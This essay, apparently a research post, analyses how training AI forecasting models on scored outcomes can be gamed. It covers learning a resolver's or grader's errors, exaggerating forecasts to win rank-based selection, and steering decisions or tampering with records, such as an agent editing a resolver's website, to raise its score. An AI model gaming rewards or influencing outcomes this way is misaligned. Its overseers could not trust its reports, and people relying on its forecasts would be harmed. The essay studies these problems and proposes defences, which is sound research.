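On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer to a question and puts up money as a guarantee. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands. A dispute can lead to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposed answers, or about one dispute per 100 answers. The share of wrong answers could be higher or lower, because people can dispute a correct answer or overlook a wrong one.

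In one dispute, traders disagreed over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit in public between May 22 and June 30, 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others objected that the pieces did not match or that he wore no tie. UMA's token holders ruled that it was not a suit, so traders who had bet "no" won. The market had over $200 million in trading. Losing traders complained that a few large holders had too much power, but UMA's co-founder rejected claims of manipulation.

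A larger dispute followed in June 2026, when the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement. *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a report by 杨 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains that for a yes, an agreement had to state that military hostilities had ended or would end permanently. A temporary ceasefire did not count. The interim agreement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days, but traders who wanted a yes pointed out that Pakistan's prime minister had described the agreement as an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

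Polymarket's Iran peace market resolved yes, with almost $480 million at stake, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026). Losing traders objected that the document only promised 60 days of talks towards a final agreement, and that the official signing took place on June 17, two days after the deadline of one of the main markets. One losing trader counted seven token holders who cast more than half the votes, and at least three accounts that both bet on yes and voted for it. Before the ruling, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that nine holders controlled half the voting power.

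Trading continued during the dispute, so people could bet on how the token holders would rule as well as on the agreement itself. Training a model on this question would also have rewarded it for predicting the ruling. A model that read the rules strictly and judged a permanent agreement only 10% likely would have received a Brier score of 0.81, and the update would have reinforced rollouts that gave higher probabilities.

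Sometimes neither answer fits. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won. Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true.

### Learning the resolver's habits

A model can learn to predict mistakes caused by a resolver's habits, such as how it checks sources. Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US transport department would list any new road safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Gemini 3 Pro answered after seeing only that the current page was last updated within that period. Claude Opus 4.5 either looked for saved copies of the page or reported that it could not verify the answer. Training on outcomes recorded by Gemini could therefore reward a model for predicting when a page will change.

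Resolvers also differ in how literally they take the wording. One of Kota's questions required a budget bill to cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid and become law. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no source explicitly said the bill had become law. Kalshi recorded the answer as yes. A forecaster scored by those models would do better to lower its forecasts whenever explicit confirmation might be hard to find.

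When a model answers in words, it can also learn which phrasings a grader accepts. OpenForecaster's grader has to accept "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" for "Geoffrey Hinton", but the same tolerance might lead it to accept an answer that is too vague. If vaguer wording raised the chance of acceptance from 20% to 30%, the expected value of OpenForecaster's combined reward for accuracy and calibration would rise from 0.24 to 0.39, although the forecast would be less informative.

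Chandak and colleagues used a different grader for testing than for training. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers, which suggests that quirks of the training grader did not greatly inflate the test results, although both graders could still make some of the same mistakes.

Wen and colleagues show that even contested rulings are fairly predictable. They asked five language models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions using information from before the final decision, and the best model agreed with the ruling 89.6% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the rulings were right, and some of it may come from leakage, because the experiment relied on instructions to keep the models away from later web pages.

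No published experiment appears to show a forecasting model learning a resolver's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from models that answer medical and scientific questions and have their answers graded by another model against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that training with a weak grader produced large gains that mostly disappeared when three stronger models graded the answers. For example, the trained models learned to satisfy only part of a multi-part criterion. Stronger graders reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

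*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that under a weak medical grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. The share showed no such trend under a strong grader. Essays offer many more ways to exploit a grader's errors than a single probability does, so yes-or-no forecasters are probably less exposed to this problem than models like OpenForecaster.

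### Close reading and exploitation

Forecasters need to read resolution rules closely. Someone who noticed the word "permanent" and the June 15 deadline in the Iran market understood the question better than someone who forecast peace in general. This skill is also useful outside forecasting, such as in reading contracts and laws.

A model starts exploiting the resolution process when it adjusts its forecast for the resolver's expected mistakes in applying the rules. A practical test is whether the forecast would stay the same if a careful resolver with complete evidence replaced the actual one. A forecast that is low because the deadline is too early would pass, while one that is low because the resolver will not find the official register would fail.

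The test does not settle every case. No further evidence could show whether Zelensky's outfit was a suit, because the rules did not define one precisely enough, so predicting how people will use the word is a legitimate part of the forecast. A trader also wants to predict the ruling, since it determines who gets paid. That prediction is much less useful to a shipping company that wants to know whether the Strait of Hormuz will stay open.

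Developers could ask the model for both the probability that the event will satisfy the written rules and the probability that the resolver will record a yes. They can score only the second against ordinary records. To train the first, they would need carefully checked answers for at least some of the questions.

### Which fixes help?

Using several resolvers helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kota's three models were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. It was actually right 82.9% of the time, or 83.4% when confident votes were given more weight. When one of the models, DeepSeek, was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

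Accuracy was only 76% when the models debated, a drop of almost seven points. Kota blames confident but wrong arguments, but the debate turned 45 right answers into wrong ones and 43 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss too small to explain the drop. Most of it must have come from worse answers before the debate, perhaps because the models received different instructions.

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that the recorded outcome may be wrong. Kota's vote was right on 88% of questions when the models agreed and on 58% when they did not. On the 47% of questions where they agreed with high confidence, it was right 97.9% of the time. But training only on those questions could bias the forecasts, because resolvers may find it easier to agree that a famous event happened than that an obscure one did. Sending the other questions to a person avoids this problem but takes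 time. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance.

Auditors make better use of their time by checking surprising results. In the example with a true probability of 1% and an error rate of 3%, only 3.9% of questions are recorded as yes. If a person checks all of these and corrects the false ones, the best-scoring forecast falls from 3.9% to 0.97%, almost exactly the true probability. For 10,000 such questions, this would take about 85 hours, compared with more than 2,100 hours to check everything. The auditor must correct the false records rather than drop those questions, because dropping them would reward overconfidence.

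However, a mistake that the model has learned to predict no longer looks surprising, so developers also need to check a random sample of records. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar method for written answers, grading them every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger one. In forecasting, a growing gap between the model's score on ordinary records and its score on carefully checked ones would suggest that it was learning the resolver's mistakes.

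Clearer rules prevent some disputes, but it is hard to tell in advance which rules need work. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which later led to disputes. The best model predicted which ones were disputed with 57% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from how events unfold, such as conflicting reports or late official confirmation.

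Question creators can also clarify a question's rules later, and Nechepurenko counted 1,549 such clarifications on Polymarket. Most came after the question was registered but before anyone proposed an answer. A backtest should use the rules as they stood on the forecast date, because a later clarification may contain clues about the outcome.

Dropping doubtful questions before anyone knows the outcome or sees a forecast keeps the score proper. Bosse and colleagues did this with separate agents that rated each question's quality, clarity and ease of resolution. Only 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained after this screening and the removal of duplicates. Human forecasters still judged 8% of a sample of 149 ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The screening also makes training less varied, since questions about obscure official decisions are among the hardest to resolve and so are more likely to be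 dropped.

If developers know the error rates, they can correct the score for them. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) proves that a suitable adjustment makes a score strictly proper again. For the Brier score with a 3% error rate in both directions, developers can simply replace the recorded outcomes 1 and 0 with 1.032 and −0.032. On average, these values equal the true outcome, so the honest forecast again has the best expected score.

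Correcting for wrongly recorded outcomes requires error rates, which are hard to estimate. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project on predicting which scientific findings will hold up, estimates them from all its participants' forecasts. In model training, rollouts share the same weights and often the same misconceptions, so their agreement would be poor evidence that a recorded outcome is right. A single average error rate would also correct too little for questions about obscure events and too much for questions about famous ones.

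## When does it pay to gamble on correlated questions?

Many forecasting questions depend on the same uncertain event. A US presidential election, for example, affects the answers to questions about tariffs, student loans and foreign aid. A forecaster who correctly guesses the outcome of such a shared cause can do well on all of those questions.

Under a proper score, forecasters have no reason to misreport on questions that share a cause, because their expected total is still the sum of their expected scores on each question. A prize for finishing first changes this, because the winner needs to beat the other forecasters only once.

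### A bet on an election

Suppose candidates A and B have equal chances of winning an election. Before the result, forecasters answer 100 questions about events that each have a 90% chance of happening if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. The honest forecast for every event is 50%. The table compares this forecast with two ways of betting on A.

| Forecast on every question | Average Brier score if A wins | Average Brier score if B wins | Overall average |
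|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 90% does much worse on average than one who honestly says 50%. But if nine other forecasters all say 50%, the one who says 90% wins the prize half the time. An honest tenth forecaster would tie with the others and have a one in ten chance of winning it.

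Forecasting 60% works just as well against honest rivals and worsens the score by only 0.01 on average. But rivals can do the same, and if A wins, the forecaster closest to 90% will usually come first, so competition encourages larger bets.

Asking more questions does not solve the problem, although it would if the outcomes were independent. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers a forecaster whose probabilities are 10 percentage points off on events with a true probability of 50%. This forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 independent questions, and a 2% chance over 400. In the election example, a forecaster who says 60% is also 10 points off, but beats the honest one half the time whether there are 100 questions or 400.

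The log score has the same weakness. In an example by Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether a series of other coins will land heads two thirds or one third of the time. A forecaster can guess which and give that probability for every toss. The expected log score per toss is then −0.64 if the guess is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. The honest forecast of 50% gives −0.69 either way, so whichever way the hidden coin lands, one of the two guesses has a better expected score than the honest forecast.

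### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Contestants can gain from misreporting even on a single question. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. These forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the ones they believe.

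Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, and a rival says 90%. If the first forecaster honestly says 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she believes her chance of winning rises to 80%.

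They also prove that no contest can make honesty strictly better than every alternative if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many forecasts, but the outcomes can combine in only a finite number of ways. Some different forecasts must therefore win in exactly the same cases, so a forecaster who honestly believes one of them has no incentive to report it rather than another.

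The best misreport also depends on a contestant's position in the standings. MacKay's mathematics department at the University of York runs prediction contests for football tournaments. MacKay was leading the first one, in 2010, with a few games left, and switched to more cautious forecasts to protect the lead. These were almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the colleague in second place had been copying throughout the contest. MacKay won by 0.002, which is close enough that it could have been luck.

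Players who are behind have the opposite incentive. After the department switched to the log score, some players put 100% on one outcome in late matches and finished with a score of minus infinity. Collecting all the forecasts before the first match would stop players from reacting to the rankings, but they could still gamble from the start.

### What contestants have done

Some successful contestants have described making this kind of gamble. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) reports on a contest in which 508 people answered up to 71 questions about the coming year. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, tried to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer, because "last place was no worse than second". He thought other people were underestimating the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore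 gave the linked questions higher probabilities than he would have given each one alone. He expected that he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, also gave up some expected accuracy for a better chance of a very high score. According to the entry form, contestants had nothing to gain from dishonest forecasts. Stein-Perlman replied that this was false for anyone who cared only about winning.

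In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled both the games and the forecasts that other contestants would probably submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. According to interview excerpts in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf estimated that honest forecasts had a 15% chance of finishing in the top five and the optimised submission a 25% chance. The optimised submission used two entries, so part of the gain came from the second entry.

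These accounts show that some people misreport to win. They don't show how common this is, because the contestants who explained their methods were mostly those whose gambles had succeeded.

Rank-based prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing information, because sharing helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that sharing did not benefit them. The organisers of a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize eventually required at least three comments from each participant. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying groups for the accuracy of their combined forecast, so that members gain from helping each other.

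A contestant could go further and spread false information. Sempere and Lawsen found no urgent problem of this kind on forecasting platforms, but they describe fake polls that misled traders on PredictIt, a betting market. After one poll showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents. The poll's creators may have wanted attention more than profit.

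### How often does the best forecaster win?

Sempere and Lawsen also simulated how much a contestant can gain by misreporting. They gave one forecaster perfect knowledge of the probabilities in a contest with 30 rivals and five questions with numerical answers. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much above the 9.7% expected by chance among 31 contestants.

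Distorting one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%. The best distortion moved the forecast's centre by 50 units, about two and a half times the typical spread of the true distribution, and also changed the forecast's stated spread. Distorting the spread of two forecasts raised the chance to 17.3%. These gains may be slightly too high, because Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the best. The incentive to distort a single answer became much weaker after about ten questions.

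In another of their simulations, with ten yes-or-no questions, forecasters in the most successful group took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Honest skilled forecasters were less likely to reach the top five than any other group, including unskilled forecasters.

Even if everyone is honest, the best forecaster may have little chance of winning a large contest. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The forecasters' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most accurate forecaster never won, and the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate.

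This happened because the best forecasters gave almost identical answers and so got almost identical scores. The less accurate forecasters' answers varied more, and a few happened to err towards the actual outcomes on most questions. In a two-person contest, by contrast, a forecaster whose typical error was 5 points smaller won about 75% of the time.

The result depends on Aldous's assumptions. When typical errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters did have a higher chance of winning, although the winner was still often not one of the very best. Aldous also assumed that forecasters made independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

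The follow-up to the 2022 contest suggests that its winners had both skill and luck. Five of the top 15 entered again and scored in the 88th percentile on average, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). That is well above average but far from the top of a field of thousands. One exception was the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger, who came seventh in 2022 and finished behind only four people in 2023.

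### Where model development rewards rank

Reinforcement learning on a proper score does not normally create a contest, even when the algorithm compares rollouts. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) designed a payment rule that gives each forecaster in a group their own score minus the average score of the others. Honest reporting still maximizes each forecaster's expected payment. RLOO, an alternative to GRPO, uses the same formula to compare rollouts.

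A developer could bring back the incentive to gamble by giving a model extra reward when its average score over a batch of questions passes a threshold. For this reason, MacKay warns that a weather forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score. In the election example, if the bonus required an average Brier score below 0.20, the honest forecaster would never get it, but someone who said 90% would get it about half the time.

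Rank is more likely to matter when developers choose between models. During training, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and often keep the one with the best score on validation questions. They may also repeat the training run several times and keep the best result.

Suppose a developer has ten copies of a model. Because of random differences in training, eight forecast 50% on the election questions, one forecasts 60% and one forecasts 40%. Whichever candidate wins, one of the two biased copies gets the best score, 0.18, and the developer selects it. Its long-run average is 0.26, slightly worse than that of the eight that forecast 50%. Selection has the same effect as a successful gamble, even though no copy was trying to win.

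Population training repeats this selection. Developers train many copies side by side and regularly replace the worst with duplicates of the best, so a bias that suits recent events can spread through the whole population.

Public leaderboards give companies a reason to gamble, because they benefit from ranking first. If a company entered two systems, one betting on each candidate, one of them would beat every honest rival whichever candidate won. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't describe anything a company has done.

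### Thousands of questions from one history

Shared causes can also distort training when nobody selects by rank. When many questions share a cause, the model is lucky or unlucky on all of them together, so lucky and unlucky updates no longer cancel.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 questions like those in the election example, and A won. About 900 of them resolved yes, so a model that cannot tell the questions apart earns the highest reward by forecasting 90% on each. The rewards don't reflect that B could just as easily have won. The proper score would favor a forecast of 50% if training averaged over many possible histories, but training uses only the history that occurred.

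A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little such data can teach about how often events happen. If n outcomes each have a correlation of ρ with every other, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes for estimating the overall frequency of yes. In the election example ρ is 0.64, so 1,000 questions are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Even if ρ were only 0.01, 10,000 questions would be worth about 99.

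Real training sets cover many countries and subjects, so no single event links all their questions this closely. Shared causes also interfere less with what a model learns by comparing questions from the same period. For example, a model can learn that ministers under investigation resign more often than other ministers, whoever won the last election.

The harm depends on what the model learns from the rest. If it learns only that A won, that does little damage, though it won't help with the next election. If it learns a general habit, such as expecting challengers to beat incumbents, it may apply that habit to elections where it is wrong. The training reward would have risen without any improvement in forecasting, which fits the definition of reward hacking even though the cause was how one election happened to turn out.

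A test set from the same period as the training questions may not reveal the problem. Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines describes training questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and test questions from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but a major event that spring could have affected the answers in both sets. A bias that happened to suit 2025 would then have improved both the training reward and the test score. The published results do not show whether this happened.

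Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models bet consistently on one version of the future. They note that models' answers to related questions often contradict one another, which would make such a bet less effective. The evidence of gambling therefore comes from human contests, proofs and simulations.

Developers could look for a bet by asking a model for the chance that A wins, the chance of another event if A wins, and the chance of that event if A loses. If it answers 50%, 90% and 10%, its overall forecast for the event should be 50%. An overall forecast of 90% would mean that the model was treating A's victory as certain. This check would not catch a model that had learned to overestimate A's chances, because its answers would still be consistent with each other.

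### Testing on separate periods

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates must differ between periods, so that an event such as the 2024 US election is uncertain in only one of them.

Averaging scores over several periods works well against large bets. Suppose each period has its own election and the same number of questions. A forecaster who bets 90% on one candidate beats the honest forecaster half the time over one period, a quarter of the time over two and an eighth of the time over three. Smaller bets are harder to detect. A forecaster who says 60% needs to be right about only two of three elections to get the better average score, so it still beats the honest forecaster half the time over three periods. However, a bet this small does little harm.

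Separate periods would help in training too, since they would expose the model to more independent events. But the period available for backtesting is short, and some events affect almost everything at once. Paleka and colleagues give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

Better error bars can at least show how weak the evidence is. If A wins the election, the forecaster who said 90% leads the honest one by 0.16 over 1,000 questions. The usual standard error treats the questions as independent and comes to about 0.008, so the lead looks overwhelming. A clustered standard error groups questions that share a cause and measures how much the results vary between groups. One election provides only one group, so the developer can't calculate a clustered standard error and has no sound basis for preferring either forecaster.

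The same problem affects MacKay's rule of thumb for comparing two forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by 10 points, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions is good evidence that one is better. The rule assumes independent outcomes. In the election example, the forecaster who says 60% leads by 0.07 when A wins, despite being worse on average.

Clustering requires someone to decide which questions belong together, and the links may become obvious only later. At the start of 2022, few people would have grouped questions about inflation and cryptocurrency prices with one about Ukraine, although Kupyn did. With only a few groups, the clustered error is also unreliable.

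### Prizes by lottery

Contest organisers can remove the incentive to gamble by awarding the prize through a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues designed one called ELF. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of winning. For a single question, ELF changes this chance by

(own score − average score of the others) / n

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. For several questions, ELF averages the chances. A forecaster's chance of winning is then an average of proper scores, so honesty is the best policy however closely the questions are linked.

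In the election example with ten forecasters, the one who says 90% has an 11.6% chance of the prize if A wins and a 5.2% chance if B wins. The average is 8.4%, lower than the 10% chance from being honest. Under a prize for first place, the same bet raised the chance from 10% to 50%.

Dividing each score by the sum of everyone's scores, instead of subtracting as ELF does, would also produce chances that add up to 100%. But it would reward misreporting, because that sum depends on the outcome, as the divisor in GRPO does.

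ELF is bad at finding the best forecaster, who can never have more than a 2/n chance of winning. In a contest with 300 people, that is less than 1%. Sempere and Lawsen point out a related problem with lotteries in general. If better forecasts earn only a few more tickets, people have little reason to work hard, but if the best forecasts earn most of the tickets, the incentive to gamble returns. Contestants may also care more about the prestige of a high rank than about the prize.

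A second design, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. However, Witkowski and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the best strategy only if forecasters believe the questions are independent. With ten forecasters and 10,000 questions that all depend on one election, someone who said 90% would again win about half the time.

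No contest design can fully overcome this problem. Witkowski and colleagues consider an extreme case in which every question is a copy of the first. The extra questions then provide no information about who is best, so they can't improve any rule for choosing a winner.

Lotteries are more useful for public leaderboards, where companies may respond to incentives, than for choosing checkpoints. A checkpoint does not adjust its forecasts to be selected, and a developer would not want to release one picked largely at random. Developers can instead test the chosen checkpoint again on questions from a different period before trusting its score.

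Developers can also average the forecasts of several training runs instead of keeping only the highest-scoring one. If one run leans towards A and another towards B, averaging cancels the two biases, whereas picking the higher scorer keeps one of them. But averaging cannot remove a bias that every run learned from the same history.

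## Could a model raise its score by influencing the outcome?

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event. McCarthy's 1956 paper stated this assumption, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Published forecasts often violate it. A warning about a bank can make depositors withdraw their money, and a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another road. Forecasts that bring about what they predict are called self-fulfilling, and those that prevent it are called self-defeating.

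### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose a bank has a 40% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast moves that chance halfway toward the forecast. Publishing 40% changes nothing, so that forecast is accurate. Publishing 0% reassures depositors and lowers the chance to 20%.

If c is the chance of a run after publication and r is the forecast, the expected Brier score is c(1 − c) + (r − c)², where lower is better. The accurate forecast of 40% scores 0.24. The forecast of 0% is wrong by 20 points but scores better, at 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, because the forecaster can reduce the first term, c(1 − c), unlike in the original proof.

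The table shows the best forecast for different strengths of influence. The accurate forecast of 40% scores 0.240 in every row.

| Change in the chance per 10-point change in the forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of a run after that forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 2 points | 37% | 39% | 0.239 |
| 4 points | 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 5 points | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
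| 9 points | 0% | 4% | 0.040 |

Weak influence improves the Brier score by less than 0.001, which training noise would easily hide. Strong influence makes the best forecast almost accurate, but only because the forecast changes the bank's prospects, in this example by saving it. If the initial chance of a run were 60%, the best forecast in the last row would be 100%, and the chance of a run would rise to 96%. The Brier score is equally good whether the forecast saves the bank or makes a run more likely.

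In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's belief about the event once the forecast is public. They prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast sometimes scores better than an honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

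There can also be several honest forecasts. In the paper's bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if published. The paper's formula implies that forecasting a run at 100% would make one 94.6% likely and give the best expected Brier score, 0.054. An honest forecast of 10% would have an expected score of 0.09.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as a developer wants. These scores reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to honest.

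### Forecasts that guide a decision

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. In an example by Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 surge is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the surge. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong, but if the forecast is 50% or lower, the surge is certain to happen. The Brier score is best at exactly 50%, which gives officials no useful information and doesn't prevent the surge.

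Asking for the chance of a surge with distancing and the chance without it solves this problem, because both questions have correct answers (0% and 100%). But people can then check only the forecast for the option the officials choose, which gives the forecaster a reason to steer their decision.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A manager will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chance is 50% for project A and 25% for project B. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose A and gets an expected log score of −0.69, where higher is better. A forecaster who falsely gives A a 20% chance leads the manager to choose B and gets −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's. The lie goes undetected because project A is never carried out.

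Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can rule out such steering if it treats all outcomes alike and the manager always picks the option with the best forecast. The manager can remove the incentive to steer by choosing at random, with every option having some chance of selection, but few hospitals would be willing to sometimes give a treatment they expect to fail. Rewarding the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out also works, but someone must first put a value on every possible result.

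Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each relative to the others, as Kilgour and Gerchak's payment rule does. Steering the manager towards a predictable project helps all the forecasters equally, so none gains an advantage. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer decisions even when the environment encouraged it. The same training also removed steering that models had already learned, faster than removing the incentive did.

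### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose hiding a small random share of forecasts from everyone. A program scores the hidden forecasts against what happens. Forecasts that people read get a reward of zero whatever the outcome. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the first bank example, that prediction is a 40% chance of a run.

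One experiment tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 would earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be without its influence.

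People usually want a warning to help prevent the outcome it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of future risks should be self-negating. If an engineer reads that a dam is likely to fail and repairs it, the warning was useful even though the dam held.

The method requires many forecasts because developers can train only on the hidden ones. If they hide 5% of forecasts, they need 100,000 to get 5,000 rewards. Someone must also carry out the relevant action without seeing the forecast. For example, a forecast about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment while the forecast is hidden. Nobody may ask a second model the same question to replace a hidden forecast, because the second answer could influence the outcome used to score the first.

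### When can training reward influence?

A model can increase its training reward by influencing the outcome only if its output affects the world before the question resolves and the reward depends on the result. Training on past events doesn't meet this condition, because nothing a model writes now can change whether a minister resigned last year.

| Kind of training | Can the model affect the outcome? | Examples |
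|---|---|---|
| Past questions | No | Turtel and colleagues, OpenForecaster, Mantic, AlphaBet |
| Live questions, private forecasts, web search only | Hardly at all | FutureWorld |
| Live questions, published forecasts | Yes | No published run known |
| Live questions, with tools for posting, trading or sending messages | Yes, and more directly | No published run known |

FutureWorld's questions are still unresolved when the model answers them, but its training system stores the forecasts until the outcomes are known. As long as nobody reads them, they resemble Armstrong and O'Rourke's hidden forecasts. The model's only tool is a search engine, which it cannot use to change an outcome such as the temperature in Dallas.

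Publishing the forecasts would affect some outcomes more than others. One of FutureWorld's test questions asks which words Google will use on its next earnings call, and an executive who had read the forecast could easily make it come true. Han and colleagues also describe Echo, a live system from UniPat AI that rewards the forecasting process according to a list of criteria. That reward does not depend on outcomes, so a model would gain nothing by changing an event.

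Whether a model learns to influence outcomes also depends on the training algorithm. Some methods treat the recorded outcome as fixed and move the forecast in the direction that would have scored better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that these methods tend towards honest forecasts even when the forecasts affect events. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which most developers of forecasting models use, can instead reinforce influencing the outcome if that raises the reward.

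Comparing rollouts on the same question may provide some protection, although the following calculation is not a published result. Suppose developers publish the average of four rollouts in the first bank example. Three of the forecasts are 40% and one is 0%, so the average is 30% and the chance of a run falls to 35%. The 0% forecast gets an expected Brier score of 0.35, and the others get 0.23. The lower chance of a run improves all four scores, but the update depends on the differences between them, so it discourages the 0% forecast, which scored worst. Hudson's rule works in a similar way. If developers instead published single forecasts and used PPO, a 0% forecast would score 0.20, which is better than the learned estimate of 0.24, and the update would reinforce it.

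Comparing rollouts does not stop a model from raising its score by influencing the outcome if a single rollout can act secretly. A rollout that arranged for the event to happen and forecast 100% would score higher than three others that had no information about the plan.

Hudson also describes less direct ways a model could come to influence outcomes. Developers who choose checkpoints by their scores on published live forecasts could select one whose forecasts happen to be self-fulfilling. A model trained only on past events might learn to compare the expected scores of possible forecasts, and after release it could take into account how each forecast would affect the outcome. The evidence that models learn to influence outcomes comes from toy models, and nobody appears to have observed this in a language model trained on forecasting scores.

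### What bettors have done

People who bet on events have a reason to interfere with them. On April 15, 2026, a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded an unusual temperature jump. According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), an anonymous trader had bet $119 that the temperature would pass the equivalent of 64°F and made a profit of $21,398. No other station in the area recorded the jump, and the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. Other Polymarket users suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

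France's weather service inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint, Insurance Journal reported in *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). People had bet about $1.4 million on the affected contracts. Police opened an investigation, but the reports do not establish who caused the jump or whether the trader was involved. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport.

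If someone did heat the sensor, they changed the record but not the weather. Insurance Journal also mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. Changing the story could have affected how a market resolved without changing what happened. The record is often easier to change than the event, and a model's reward depends on the record. An agent that could edit a website used by the resolver could raise its score in the same way.

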